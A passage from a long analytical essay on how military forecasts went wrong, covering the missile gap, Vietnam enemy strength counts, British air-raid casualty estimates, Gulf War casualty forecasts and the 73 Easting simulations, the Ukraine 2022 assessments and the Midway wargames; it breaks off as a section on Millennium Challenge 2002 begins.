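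The early numbers were so wrong because nobody had counted any missiles. According to a 1961 memorandum in the State Department's published records, the June figure rested on a belief that the Soviets had been deploying their first ICBM steadily for several years. Analysts assumed this deployment programme and calculated how many launchers it would have produced by then. An American planner who took 50 to 100 as the current Soviet strength was using someone else's forecast as a baseline input.

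*Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the 1960 estimate, followed "an extensive re-examination of all available evidence" on Soviet production and deployment, but re-examining the same evidence had not made the count much more accurate. By September 1961 analysts had new evidence, much of it from reconnaissance satellites. They had identified ICBM bases for the first time, partly because the bases resembled the launch sites at the Soviet test range. They believed they had good coverage of more than half the territory where bases were most likely, and many of the places they had suspected turned out to be empty. They had also missed some locations, since two of the five confirmed or possible bases were in places nobody had suspected.

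The agencies now concluded that the first Soviet ICBM was powerful and reliable but too cumbersome to deploy widely. They thought the Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few and wait for a better missile. The Air Force's intelligence chief disagreed, reasoning that the Soviets must have deployed the missile in substantial numbers because it had been available early and had performed well.

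Self-interest can't fully explain the overestimates. The Air Force had an obvious interest in a large Soviet threat, because it would operate most of the American missiles built in reply, and its figures were consistently the highest. But the Army and Navy had less reason to exaggerate, and their 1960 forecast was still at least double the September 1961 estimate. Combining the three 1960 forecasts would not have helped, because their average was 133. Analysts did not exaggerate every Soviet missile force. They had estimated about 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles aimed mainly at Europe, and the September evidence supported that number, although it showed that the missiles were at fixed sites, not in mobile units as analysts had thought.

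The missile gap's effect on American weapons purchases is harder to establish than its place in Kennedy's campaign. According to John D. Gresham, writing for the Warfare History Network, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara wanted to match the new Minuteman missile force to the Soviet one, while the head of Strategic Air Command pressed for some 10,000 Minutemen. The United States eventually built about 1,000, still many times the 75 to 125 Soviet launchers that the agencies expected by mid-1963. The estimate of current Soviet strength had fallen at least sixfold from the CIA's 1960 forecast, but the American programme did not shrink to match. McNamara may have been planning for the longer term, since the agencies still expected in their September estimate that the Soviets would want several hundred launchers, or the programme may have had too much support to cut. Either way, the false count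 seems to have affected the size of the American force less than the story of the missile gap implies.

CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* found that the agencies' forecasts in the 1960s generally made the opposite mistake and put future Soviet forces too low, because analysts didn't recognise how much the Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile deployments. Lowering every Soviet figure to correct for the missile gap would have made these forecasts worse.

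### The 175 Soviet divisions

For much of the Cold War, Western officials and journalists compared armies by counting divisions. In the early 1950s Time magazine counted the divisions the Western allies could muster against "Russia's 175 divisions". It credited Britain with seven and a half, spread around the world, two of them available to NATO.

If a Soviet division was as strong as a Western one, the allies had little hope of stopping an invasion without nuclear weapons, and money spent on a few more divisions would be wasted. The comparison therefore mattered to NATO's choice of strategy. In 1961 and 1962 the Kennedy administration urged its allies to prepare for a longer defence with conventional forces, and the argument went on for most of the decade.

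The economist Alain Enthoven ran the Pentagon office that analysed military needs and costs under McNamara. In *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), Enthoven and Smith describe how the office examined the 175 divisions. The divisions existed, but each was smaller than an American one, and many lacked their full number of soldiers. The count was right, but it was a mistake to treat these divisions as equal to American ones.

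Counting divisions instead of soldiers can exaggerate an army's advantage. Suppose Red has 100 divisions that should have 10,000 soldiers each, but half of them have only 3,000, so Red has 650,000 soldiers in total. Blue has 30 full divisions of 18,000, or 540,000 soldiers. Red's advantage is 3.3 to 1 in divisions but only 1.2 to 1 in soldiers. Lanchester's square law squares these ratios, so a model that uses it would give Red an 11-fold advantage in strength based on divisions, but only about a 1.4-fold advantage based on soldiers.

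A later discussion published by the National Academies calls divisions "quite inexact" as a unit of measurement and describes how NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact sorted theirs by readiness. Divisions in the lower categories were short of people, kept most of their weapons in storage and seldom trained. Counting only the most ready divisions gave roughly 50 for the Warsaw Pact and 36 for NATO, including 10 French ones.

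Leaving out the less ready divisions can also be a mistake. An army can fill them with reservists, so how much they matter depends on how long the war lasts. They would contribute little to a surprise attack, but after a few months of mobilisation they might decide the outcome. The Germans faced this problem in 1941, when poorly armed new Soviet divisions kept arriving.

Enthoven and Smith were describing their own office's success. The corrected comparison removed a bad reason for thinking that a larger conventional force was pointless, but it could not settle NATO's argument by itself, because European governments also had political and economic reasons to resist such a force.

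### The Vietnam order-of-battle dispute

In May 1967 the US military command in Saigon (MACV) estimated that the enemy had 292,000 people in South Vietnam. That month the CIA told a senior State Department official that the total was probably about 500,000 and perhaps higher. Sam Adams, the CIA analyst who had studied the question most closely, had already estimated 600,000.

The dispute is unusually well documented. The historian Edwin Moïse notes that a huge amount of information came out in 1984 and 1985, at the trial of a lawsuit that General William Westmoreland, MACV's former commander, brought against the broadcaster CBS. Harold Ford's *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers* adds cables from the agency's files and interviews with participants. Ford, a CIA officer with friends on both sides, clearly favours the agency's working analysts over MACV, though he is also hard on the analysts'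 superiors.

MACV and the CIA disagreed far more about the enemy's irregulars than about its regular units. The irregulars included guerrillas, part-time village militia and secret militia. MACV put their number at 112,760, a figure it had got from South Vietnamese province chiefs and had not changed for more than a year and a half. George Allen, a CIA analyst, recalled that MACV had done almost no research on these forces and was still relying on a "guesstimate" that his own team had made in 1962. CIA analysts working from captured documents thought the true number might be 250,000 to 300,000.

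MACV's officers also argued that part-time militia did not belong in the total. The militia were hard to classify, there was little solid intelligence about them, and the officers thought they had no military significance. CIA analysts pointed out that the North Vietnamese commander, Vo Nguyen Giap, gave the militia an important strategic role. The CIA's Saigon station added that Viet Cong civilians did many jobs that full-time soldiers did on the American side, which made it misleading to compare the two sides' totals.

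People could reasonably disagree about whether to count the self-defence militia, but that doesn't explain why MACV's total had to stay below 300,000. MACV's commanders had chosen the total first, and their analysts had to find categories that fitted it. In August 1967 Westmoreland's deputy, General Creighton Abrams, warned Washington that including the militia would raise the total to between 420,000 and 431,000. He wrote that MACV had been giving the press a figure of about 299,000 and projecting "an image of success", and that reporters would draw a gloomy conclusion from the increase. Allen recalled that Colonel Gaines Hawkins, the head of MACV's order-of-battle section, privately agreed with the CIA's figure of 500,000 but said he had orders to stay within 300,000. Hawkins later testified that the limit was political.

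The low total also supported MACV's claim that it was wearing the enemy down. MACV predicted that enemy losses would soon exceed replacements. Even if they did, the length of the war would depend on the size of the remaining force. A force that shrinks by 5,000 people a month takes five years to disappear if it starts with 300,000, and ten if it starts with 600,000.

Jake Blood describes three conferences in 1967 at which officials tried to agree on the size of enemy forces in Vietnam. The CIA and MACV seemed close to agreement until MACV's intelligence staff got new leaders. In September George Carver, who handled Vietnam for the CIA's director, led a team to Saigon and cabled home that MACV was stonewalling, "obviously under orders". Three days into the talks he accepted most of MACV's position. The two sides settled on 249,000 plus 85,000 political workers, and gave no number for the militia.

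The joint intelligence estimate released in November gave at most 208,000 regulars and guerrillas, compared with 285,000 to 305,000 in the previous year's estimate. Much of the apparent fall came from leaving groups out. The estimate explained this deep in the text, but senior readers were more likely to remember the table in the conclusions. By the time the estimate came out, MACV had also told the press that enemy strength had dropped by 43,000.

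On 30 January 1968, the enemy launched the Tet Offensive, attacking 39 of South Vietnam's 44 provincial capitals and Saigon itself. MACV estimated that 77,000 people took part and 38,600 of them died. At the usual rate of 1.5 wounded for each person killed, total casualties would have been 96,500, more than the number of attackers. In March, a general told the president's outside advisers that the enemy had suffered a crushing defeat. The diplomat Arthur Goldberg asked, "Who, then, are we fighting?" after comparing the claimed losses with the claimed strength.

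Tet does not seem to prove either the higher or the lower figures right. Ford argues that it proved the higher totals, but a force of 300,000 could also have supplied 77,000 attackers. Carver argued that the enemy's failure to follow up the offensive showed that the lower figures had been about right, but heavy losses could have stopped a large force as well as a small one. Tet was better evidence that the irregulars mattered, since Carver himself soon suspected that secret militia had done much of the fighting in the cities. In May 1968, the CIA still put enemy strength at 450,000 to 600,000, and the military put it at 280,000 to 330,000.

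A better count also probably would not have prevented the surprise. In November and December 1967, a small team at the CIA's Saigon station sent three warnings of a nationwide offensive. Carver told the White House that the most important of them rested on questionable assumptions, and nearly all the Vietnam analysts at CIA headquarters shared his doubts. Most of the agency's Vietnam analysts believed the higher totals, but those at headquarters still misjudged the enemy's intentions, expecting it to go on fighting a long war of attrition.

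The low count may still have contributed to the surprise. The official inquiry found that estimates of enemy losses and recruitment, along with other reports, had "degraded our image of the enemy". The National Security Agency gave the best warnings in Washington, but it relied on intercepted radio messages and could not judge the size of the attack. This was partly because local and irregular forces, which included the people missing from MACV's total, seldom used radios and were among the hardest to detect.

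A higher official figure would probably have had more effect on the political shock. Westmoreland could hardly have told reporters in November that the enemy's strength was steadily declining if the government had just published a total of 500,000. It is less clear whether a higher figure would have changed policy in 1967, because McNamara had already lost faith in MACV's reports and asked the CIA for its own estimates. One CIA official had the impression that President Johnson also knew the official figure might be too low.

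### Observation, definition and unit

Analysts miscounted Soviet ICBMs because they could not see most of the places where the missiles might be, and better intelligence largely corrected the error. Better intelligence would not have settled whether a part-time village guard in Vietnam was a soldier, because that was a question of definition. A staff can deal with such questions by reporting each group separately and keeping the same groups from year to year. The count of 175 divisions used the wrong unit, and planners could have avoided this error by converting divisions into soldiers or weapons before comparing the two sides.

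More than one of these errors can affect the same number. Even with the militia included, Abrams's total was at least 69,000 below the CIA's 500,000, so the two sides also disagreed about how many people there were. A count can also go out of date. The German figure for June 1941 may have contained only a modest error of observation and still have been useless by August.

Even when everyone agrees on the number of attackers, a calculation can go wrong if the effectiveness coefficient is based on a different definition of an attacker. The siege staff expected 20 casualties a day for every 1,000 attackers, based on past battles. Suppose the records of those battles counted only fighters, while the 6,000 people outside the town include 2,000 porters. Both numbers are accurate, but multiplying them gives 120 casualties a day when the 4,000 fighters should cause only 80. Either definition would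 work if the staff used it for both numbers.

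## Forces and weapons rated wrongly

Even with an accurate count of soldiers or bombs, a staff needs an effectiveness coefficient to estimate how much damage they will do. Coefficients are harder to check than counts. A satellite photo can show how many tanks an army has, but not how well their crews will shoot. Staffs therefore take many of their coefficients from earlier wars, which were fought by different forces with different weapons.

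### British forecasts of air-raid casualties

In the late 1930s British planners feared that Germany would open a war by bombing Britain for 60 days, dropping about 600 tons a day. They assumed each ton would cause 50 casualties, a third of them fatal. Multiplying these figures gives 1.8 million casualties, including 600,000 deaths. German air attacks killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain in all of the Second World War.

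The planners forecast ten times too many deaths, and their estimate of deaths per ton of bombs was even further off. They assumed almost 17 deaths per ton, about 20 times too many, when the actual figure was slightly less than one. Their forecast of 36,000 tons partly offset this error, because it was only about half the roughly 70,000 tons that fell on Britain during the war. With the true tonnage and the same assumed deaths per ton, they would have forecast nearly 1.2 million deaths.

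Comparing the 60-day forecast with deaths over almost six years of war understates the error. Bombs killed about 13,000 civilians in September and October 1940, two of the deadliest months of the Blitz, so the forecast was about 45 times too high for a period of that length. German aircraft dropped roughly 200 tons a day in the second half of 1940, a third of the assumed rate. The planners therefore overestimated tonnage by a factor of about 3 and deaths per ton by a factor of about 15.

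The figure of 50 came from a few German raids on London in the First World War, including daylight raids that caught people in the streets. Over the whole war, about 300 tons of German bombs killed some 1,400 people in Britain, or fewer than five per ton. Averaging all the raids would have given a coefficient about three and a half times lower. That would still have been about five times too high for the Second World War, when people had better shelters and many children had left the cities. The government provided some of this protection because the forecasts had alarmed it, so part of the error came from the response to the forecast, as with the Ebola projection.

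Richard Titmuss writes in *Problems of Social Policy* (1950), a volume of Britain's official war history, that officials expected far more wounded people than the hospitals could hold. To clear beds at the start of the war, hospitals sent home about 140,000 patients, some with tuberculosis, and then waited months for air-raid casualties. A lower estimate of casualties per ton would probably have kept many of these patients in hospital. It would have been less likely to prevent the evacuation of about 1.5 million people, mostly children and mothers, in September 1939, because even at one death per ton, 600 tons of bombs a day would have killed 36,000 people in two months.

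Historians also connect the forecasts with appeasement, Britain's policy of making concessions to Hitler. Uri Bialer's *The Shadow of the Bomber* (1980) examines how the fear of air attack affected British politics. During the Munich crisis of September 1938, Neville Chamberlain told his cabinet that he had flown home over London and imagined a German bomber on the same course. But the ministers had other reasons to avoid war. Britain had not finished rearming, its military chiefs saw no way to save Czechoslovakia, and several Commonwealth governments did not want to fight.

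The error in tonnage may have mattered more to the decision at Munich than the error in casualties per ton. That same month a German air force general, Hellmuth Felmy, concluded that Germany could not defeat Britain from the air with the means it had. German bombers did not yet have bases in France and Belgium. If Chamberlain had known this, he would have had less reason to fear an immediate attack on London, whatever number of deaths per ton his advisers used, though it might not have changed his mind about Czechoslovakia.

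### The Gulf War forecasts

In the six months after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, American officials and scholars tried to estimate the losses that driving out the Iraqi army would involve. Most of the forecasts below come from the Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts*. The forecast by Trevor Dupuy, a retired colonel who built combat models from historical battle data, comes from Anderson's *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm* (2020). The actual losses come from the Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the TNDA 1990-91 Gulf War Forecast*.

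| Forecast | Method | US killed and wounded | US killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs and National Security Council, reported September 1990 | Computer models, according to the press | 20,000–30,000 | |
| Central Command medical staff, December 1990 | Not stated | 20,000 | 7,000 |
| Army planners, February 1991 | Not stated | 20,000 in the first five days | |
| Barry Posen, November 1990 | Casualty rates from Normandy in 1944 and Israel's wars of 1967 and 1973 | 4,000–10,000 | 1,000 in the low case |
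| Joshua Epstein, December 1990 | A combat model | 3,000–16,000 | 1,049–4,136 |
| Trevor Dupuy, 1990 | A combat model based on past battles | 3,337 | |
| John Mearsheimer, January 1991 | Judgement of the two armies' quality | | Under 1,000 |
| **Actual losses** | | **615** | **148** |

Nearly all the outside estimates were too high, but *Estimating Casualties in a War to Overthrow Saddam* (Brookings, 2003) finds that they were still useful. They were generally closer than the Pentagon's, and nearly all correctly predicted a short, decisive war with far fewer American casualties than in Korea or Vietnam.

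Mearsheimer's forecast is the only one in the table that the result did not contradict. But he gave an upper limit, which is easier to get right than a specific number, since 990 deaths would also have satisfied it. He also expected the Coalition, the American-led alliance, to win in a week or less. Newspapers noted after the war that he had done better than the modellers.

Anderson, an army officer, argues that the headquarters in charge of US Army forces would have forecast better with Dupuy's quantitative method than with its own. Dupuy's estimate was much closer than the Army's, but still more than five times the actual number of casualties. Epstein's model did no better, and the first official figures reportedly came from models too. One war is too little evidence for choosing between quantitative forecasting and expert judgement. The poor results added to an argument about combat models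 that was already under way before the war, when Davis and Blumenthal drafted their critique.

The early official estimates were probably based on a plan that the Coalition never carried out. It called for one Army corps and a force of Marines to attack the Iraqis in Kuwait head-on. Partly because they were worried about casualties, President Bush and his advisers instead approved a plan to send two Army corps around the Iraqi flank. The early figures may therefore have been reasonable for the original plan and helped to prevent the casualties they projected.

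The later casualty estimates were too high even for the new plan. Central Command's medical staff still expected 20,000 casualties after the plan changed. Army planners expected as many in the first five days of fighting, even though by then the Coalition had been bombing the Iraqis for about a month. Planners who have to provide hospital beds and replacement soldiers may deliberately choose a high number, because a shortage is worse than a surplus. If so, the number was a precaution that misled the people who read it as a forecast.

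### How many Iraqis there were

The forecasters also used too high a count of Iraqi soldiers. *The Perfect Enemy* (Mueller, 1995) reports that the US military estimated there were 545,000 in and around Kuwait at the start of the war. A later survey for the US Air Force found at most 336,000. Intelligence officers had identified many of the divisions correctly but had not known how far below strength they were. To avoid setting off a war too early, Washington had forbidden reconnaissance flights over Iraq and occupied Kuwait. Iraq also gave its soldiers generous leave, and many of those who went home never came back.

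Dupuy assumed 480,000 Iraqis against 435,000 Coalition ground troops. By the time the ground attack began, desertion and bombing had left 200,000 to 220,000 Iraqis, and the Coalition had about 540,000 troops. Dupuy's model therefore gave Iraq slightly more troops than the Coalition, when the Coalition had about two and a half times as many as Iraq.

In his review of the forecast, Dupuy wrote that he had underestimated the effect of the bombing, how much the attack would surprise the Iraqis, and how much better the Coalition troops would fight. He reran his model with new assumptions and got 496 casualties. But he already knew the actual figure and didn't publish the detailed calculation, so the close match is weak evidence for the model. His forecast of a 42-day war was exactly right, but partly by luck. The war consisted of 38 days of bombing and about four of ground fighting, which, according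 to the Dupuy Institute, nobody had foreseen.

Mueller thinks the overestimates of Iraqi strength led the Coalition to bomb much more than it needed to, including power stations whose loss contributed to civilian deaths after the war. He adds that the overestimates delayed the ground attack and contributed to the decision to stop the war before the Coalition had damaged the Iraqi army as much as it could. They also helped in one way, because the Coalition brought a force so intimidating that it could rout frightened Iraqi soldiers without killing many of them. Anderson identifies a drawback for the Americans, whose Army gave medical supplies priority over combat power because it expected so many wounded.

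The miscount alone doesn't explain the low losses. Lanchester's square law would turn a ratio of two and a half to one into a sixfold advantage in strength, but soldiers elsewhere in the theatre don't help in a particular battle. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996) describes several important battles in which the Americans did not outnumber the Iraqis they attacked. At Medina Ridge, an American brigade attacked an Iraqi brigade of about the same size in prepared positions and destroyed it without any American casualties.

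Past casualty rates don't explain the result either. The Coalition lost 240 of its 795,000 people, and Biddle calculates that this was less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in 1967. Posen had used Israel's victory that year, one of the most one-sided in modern warfare, as one of his baselines. A forecaster who assumed the Coalition would match it would still have predicted about ten times too many deaths.

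### Skill and technology at 73 Easting

Biddle looked for the explanation in 73 Easting, a tank battle fought on 26 February 1991 and named after a line on the map. In a sandstorm, three American cavalry troops with 68 armoured vehicles ran into a brigade of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best soldiers. They destroyed 113 Iraqi armoured vehicles and lost one of their own to Iraqi fire. Researchers later surveyed the battlefield, interviewed participants and reconstructed the movements of individual vehicles. This made it possible to rerun the battle in Janus, a US Army combat simulation, with some of the facts changed.

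Biddle's simulation included two of the Iraqis' many mistakes. They had piled loose sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground, and their forward observers did not warn the main force that the Americans were coming. It also included two American advantages: thermal sights, which can detect a tank's heat through blowing sand, and control of the air. Biddle then ran excursions, which are further runs with one or more baseline inputs deliberately changed.

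| Thermal sights | Control of the air | Iraqi positions | Iraqi warning | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Poor | None | 2 |
| Yes | Yes | Good | None | 5 |
| Yes | Yes | Poor | Given | About 2 |
| Yes | Yes | Good | Given | Almost 50 |
| No | Yes | Poor | None | 16 |
| No | Yes | Poor | Given | 39 |
| No | No | Poor | None | 40 |

In the simulation, correcting the Iraqi positions alone raises American losses by three vehicles, and correcting the warning alone hardly raises them. Correcting both brings losses to almost 50 vehicles, more than 70% of the American force, whereas adding the two separate effects would give a total of about five. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one input depends on the value of another. An analyst who corrected only one Iraqi mistake at a time would have concluded that neither mattered much.

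Either mistake gave the Americans a way to win with few losses. Their thermal sights let them see more than 1,600 metres further than the Iraqis could in the sandstorm. The sand piles stood out on the flat desert and didn't stop tank shells, so the Americans could destroy the tanks behind them before the Iraqis saw anything to shoot at. A tank in a deep enough hole stays hidden until its own commander sees a target, so the fight starts at short range, where the better sights are of little use.

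The lack of warning also helped the Americans. After weeks of bombing, many Iraqi crews had learned to stay out of their vehicles and run for shelter when they heard explosions, and some apparently mistook the American tank fire for another air raid. Even well-dug-in tanks could not fire back without their crews. With both a warning and good positions, the Iraqi crews would have been in their tanks and out of sight.

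The thermal sights also matter more when the Iraqis have warning. Taking the sights away raises American losses by about 37 vehicles in that case, and by 14 when the Iraqis have no warning. A model that gives the American tank the same effectiveness coefficient against every opponent can't reproduce both results. Its mistake is partly structural, because it assumes that a weapon's effect doesn't depend on the enemy's skill.

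American skill mattered too. In another excursion, Biddle kept both Iraqi mistakes and both American advantages but had the attackers advance in small, spread-out groups, as a poorly trained unit might. The Americans lost more than 25 vehicles because each group was too small to destroy the defenders before they could shoot back.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions in Janus. By default, the simulation gives every crew American-quality skills. The Iraqis in the run with almost 50 American losses therefore shoot and manoeuvre about as well as Americans, which makes them far better than the real Iraqi army would have been with only two faults corrected. The US Army also ran the battle with improved Iraqi positions, and its results were much closer to Biddle's runs with one mistake left in. The Army assumed shallower holes that left the turrets exposed, while Biddle's tanks could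 hide completely and then drive up a ramp to fire. Much of the increase in losses seems to depend on that ramp.

Only the first run in the table can be compared with a real battle, and its two losses are close to the one loss in the actual battle. Biddle's best outside support for the other runs comes from the US Army's National Training Center in California. Visiting American units with modern tanks practise there against a highly skilled resident force that plays an enemy with Iraqi-type equipment, and the resident force almost always wins. This suggests that a skilled opponent can overcome better equipment, but the resident force fights on ground it knows very well, and nobody uses live ammunition.

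### Would either advantage have been enough?

The political scientist Daryl Press argued that the Americans had more advantages than they needed, because either better skill or better technology alone would have produced the one-sided result. Biddle sets out Press's two main examples and answers them in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997).

Press's evidence for skill was a battle near the Burqan oil field, where US Marines with older equipment repelled an Iraqi counterattack without loss. Biddle replies that defenders have often stopped clumsy attacks at little cost. In most of the ground war, Americans were attacking prepared positions, which is normally much more dangerous, and when the Marines attacked such positions they had control of the air. The Marines also counterattacked at Burqan, but they struck Iraqis who were moving or assembling, not troops in prepared defences.

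Press used the battle of Wadi Al Batin to argue for the importance of technology. He took the close-range fighting there as a sign that the Iraqis had defended competently and lost because their shells couldn't penetrate the American M1 tank. Biddle answers that the Iraqis shot very badly. At least 76 of their T-72 tanks, firing from stationary positions at point-blank range, scored only 4 to 11 hits on American tanks in total. They still destroyed four M1s by hitting the thinner armour on the sides and rear. A more skilful defender would have set up more shots like these.

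Biddle is convincing about both battles, but his claim that a skilled army with Iraqi equipment would have inflicted heavy losses rests on the simulation and the training exercises, because no such army fought the Americans in 1991. His stronger point is that Press was answering a different question. Press wanted to explain a lopsided victory, and he put Israel's victory of 1967 in the same class. The forecasters of 1990 mostly expected a lopsided victory too, but they were wrong about how many Americans would be killed or wounded. A theory that treats 1967 and 1991 alike can't explain a tenfold difference in loss rates.

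Mueller offers a simpler explanation, that most Iraqis never intended to fight. This fits the conscripts near the border, who surrendered in large numbers, better than it fits the Republican Guard. At 73 Easting the Guard counterattacked after dark and suffered some 600 casualties, and few of its soldiers surrendered while their vehicles still worked. Bourque concludes in *Correcting Myths about the Persian Gulf War* that the Guard fought "bravely but ineptly". Forecasters who gave the whole Iraqi army the same rating for willingness to fight would have been wrong about one group or the other.

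Historians also disagree about the role of the bombing. Press (2001), in *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War*, argues that air power was neither sufficient nor necessary for the victory, and credits the better training and equipment of the American and British ground troops. Biddle agrees that the bombing did not destroy the Iraqi army, since about 2,000 of its tanks survived. But in his simulation, bombing made the ground troops more effective by keeping Iraqi crews out of their tanks, an effect that a count of tanks destroyed from the air would miss.

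### Ukraine in 2022

Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, some American intelligence officials reportedly expected Kyiv to fall within days and the war to end within weeks. Instead, the Russian army failed to take the capital and lost many soldiers and vehicles in the attempt. Cohen and O'Brien (2024), in *The Russia-Ukraine War*, treat the forecasts of a quick Russian victory as a failure of analysis and say that experts overrated Russia's forces and underrated Ukraine's.

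In a foreword to their report, the historian Hew Strachan traces part of the failure to published tables of troops and equipment. One comparison listed 900,000 active troops for Russia and 209,000 for Ukraine. But in December 2021 the Financial Times put the Russian force on the border at 175,000, fewer than Ukraine's active troops. Russia could not use its whole army in Ukraine, so the national totals were the wrong input for forecasting the invasion, even if they were accurate.

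Strachan also argues that analysts misjudged the quality of the two armies. They admired Russia's professional soldiers and their experience in Syria, but gave Ukrainians little credit for eight years of fighting in the Donbas region because they thought of that war as a "frozen" conflict. They also underestimated how hard people would fight for their own country. British, American and Canadian teams had been training Ukrainian troops for years and knew a good deal about them. But at least in Britain, officials treated the trainers' reports as records of military cooperation and did not use them to judge how well Ukraine would fight.

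Renz (2023) argues in *Western Estimates of Russian Military Capabilities and the Invasion of Ukraine* that a quick Russian victory was far from a consensus forecast, and that many experts on the Russian military did not predict one. She blames politicians and commentators for much of the exaggeration of Russian strength. They had paid little attention to the Russian army until it seized Crimea in 2014, and then went from dismissing it to treating it as formidable. Specialists warned at the time that Crimea proved little, because the Ukrainians there had not resisted. In 2016 the Norwegian analyst Tor Bukkvoll wrote that overestimating Russia had become a greater danger than underestimating it.

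Cohen wrote soon after the invasion that "most" professional scholars of the Russian military had predicted a quick victory, which is hard to reconcile with Renz's account. Renz cites many specialists but says her selection isn't exhaustive. To settle the question, somebody would have to collect all the forecasts that specialists published before the invasion, as Chretien and colleagues did with Ebola forecasts. Renz's evidence does show that some experts gave better advice than policymakers took, so the baseline inputs in official forecasts may have been worse than the best available.

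Renz also argues that nobody can measure fighting quality reliably in peacetime. Morale, leadership and corruption change over time, and their effect depends on the enemy and the kind of war. Analysts have known since at least the 1960s that counting weapons is not enough, but they have not found a dependable alternative. Biddle's experiments show that even an analyst who had known exactly how badly the Iraqis dug their positions could not have judged the effect without also knowing about their warning system and the American sights.

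This defence is more convincing for Russia than for Ukraine. Western analysts could watch the Russian army only from outside, and its recent operations had been small or had met little resistance. The Ukrainian army had been fighting for eight years, and Western officers had worked alongside it. Renz acknowledges that researchers knew comparatively little about Ukraine's forces, but she blames long-standing priorities in Western foreign policy and scholarship rather than the Russia specialists. Anyone forecasting a war still has to rate both armies, though she may be right about where the blame lies.

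Other defenders of the forecasts point out that Russia did not follow its own doctrine, which stressed concentrated force and heavy firepower. The invasion plan sent columns along several widely separated routes, apparently because Russia's leaders expected little resistance, and many soldiers learned that they were going to war only shortly before it started. On this view, analysts made a sound projection of what the Russian army could do with a sensible plan, but Russia's leaders didn't give it one. This probably excuses part of the error. But an assessment of an army should cover its commanders' judgement, and a bad Russian plan doesn't explain why Ukraine's soldiers fought so much better than expected.

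US Senator Angus King suggested that the United States would have sent Ukraine more military aid, and sent it sooner, if it had judged the Russian and Ukrainian armies correctly. Renz thinks this is hard to verify in hindsight. It is plausible, because a government that expects an army to collapse within days has little reason to send it equipment that takes months to learn to use. But Western governments also held back because they feared provoking Russia, and a higher opinion of Ukraine's army would not have removed that fear. Low expectations also didn't stop all deliveries, since Britain and the United States sent thousands of portable anti-tank missiles before the invasion. A better forecast would probably have had more effect on the supply of heavier weapons, such as artillery and air defences, which Ukraine would need in a long war.

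## Assumptions kept after the evidence turned against them

Sometimes a wargame ends badly or new data contradict a forecast before planners act, and someone has to decide whether an assumption is wrong or the test was faulty. Tests are often faulty, so rejecting a result isn't always a mistake, but the person who decides is often the one whose plan depends on the assumption.

### Japan's games before Midway

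In the spring of 1942 Admiral Yamamoto planned to attack Midway, a small American-held atoll northwest of Hawaii, to draw the US Navy's aircraft carriers into battle. He expected them to leave Hawaii only after the attack began. From 1 to 4 May his officers rehearsed the operation aboard the battleship *Yamato*. His chief of staff, Ugaki Matome, ran the games and acted as chief umpire.

In the traditional account, given in the U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (2002), several Japanese carriers sank in the game, the umpires cancelled the losses to avoid offending their superiors, and the real battle went the way the game had. The Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021) gives more detail. The player in charge of the American side sent bombers from Midway against the carriers, and an umpire rolled dice and got nine hits, enough to sink *Akagi* and *Kaga*.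 Ugaki reduced the hits to three, which kept *Akagi* afloat. *Kaga* still sank, but it was back in a later game about the next operation, against New Caledonia and Fiji. In the real battle a month later, American aircraft sank both ships and two other carriers.

Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully's history *Shattered Sword* calls the games "four days of scripted silliness", but their research also casts doubt on the main witness. The story of the dice comes from one man, the naval aviator Fuchida Mitsuo, who published it in 1951. Fuchida also claimed that Japanese aircraft were minutes from taking off against the American fleet when the dive bombers arrived. Wargame Space's *Divebombers, Mr. Rico! Zillions of 'em!* (2014) describes how Parshall and Tully used sources other than survivors' memories to check this, and the records show that the aircraft were still in their hangars. Fuchida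 may be right about the dice, but no records of the games survive to confirm it.

Rob Doane, the museum's curator, defends Ugaki's ruling. In the real battle, B-17s from Midway dropped dozens of bombs on the carriers from high altitude and every one missed, so three hits were too many and nine were even less accurate. Accepting the nine would also have taught Ugaki to fear the wrong aircraft, because dive bombers from American carriers sank his carriers. But his reasons seem to have been worse than his ruling. According to the museum, he didn't believe the Americans would be so aggressive, and he was confident the carriers could defend themselves.

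The games also had more effect than traditional accounts suggest. Naval Wargames (2011), a blog, points out that Admiral Nagumo, who commanded the carriers, received an order after the games to keep half his torpedo bombers armed for attacking ships. On the morning of the battle, his scouts had found no American ships, so he had these aircraft rearmed for a second attack on Midway. He had to reverse the rearming when a scout reported ships.

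The most important input was the position of the American carriers, three of which were already waiting northeast of Midway because American codebreakers had learned of the attack. In a Navy League account of the games, the American player did what the real American commander later did, and the umpire ruled it "impossible". If true, this was a much worse decision than changing the dice. But the museum describes an attack by bombers from the island, and without records it's hard to tell whether both events happened or one story was derived from the other.

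The games did not cause the mistake about *Yorktown*, because they ended four days before it arose. On 8 May, Japanese airmen damaged the carrier in the Coral Sea and believed they had sunk it. Japanese planners therefore expected to meet at most two American carriers at Midway. But *Yorktown* reached Hawaii on 27 May, the dockyard patched it up in about three days, and its dive bombers sank one of the four carriers Japan lost in the battle.

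The Japanese planned to check where the American carriers were by sending flying boats over Pearl Harbor and posting submarines along the route to Midway. The Japanese navy cancelled the flight because American ships had occupied the place where the flying boats were to refuel, and the submarines got into position after the carriers had passed. Nobody reported any carriers. The planners expected this if the carriers were still in port, but it would also happen if nobody had looked in time.

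### Millennium Challenge 2002

Millennium Challenge 2002 is much better documented. The US Joint Forces Command ran this three-week exercise to test new ways of fighting. It cost $250 million, involved 13,500 people, and combined computer simulation with live manoeuvres. Zenko's *Millennium Challenge* (2015) is based on the command's report and on interviews with most of the senior officials. Blue was an American force of 2007, and Red was an unnamed country that most people took to be Iraq or Iran.

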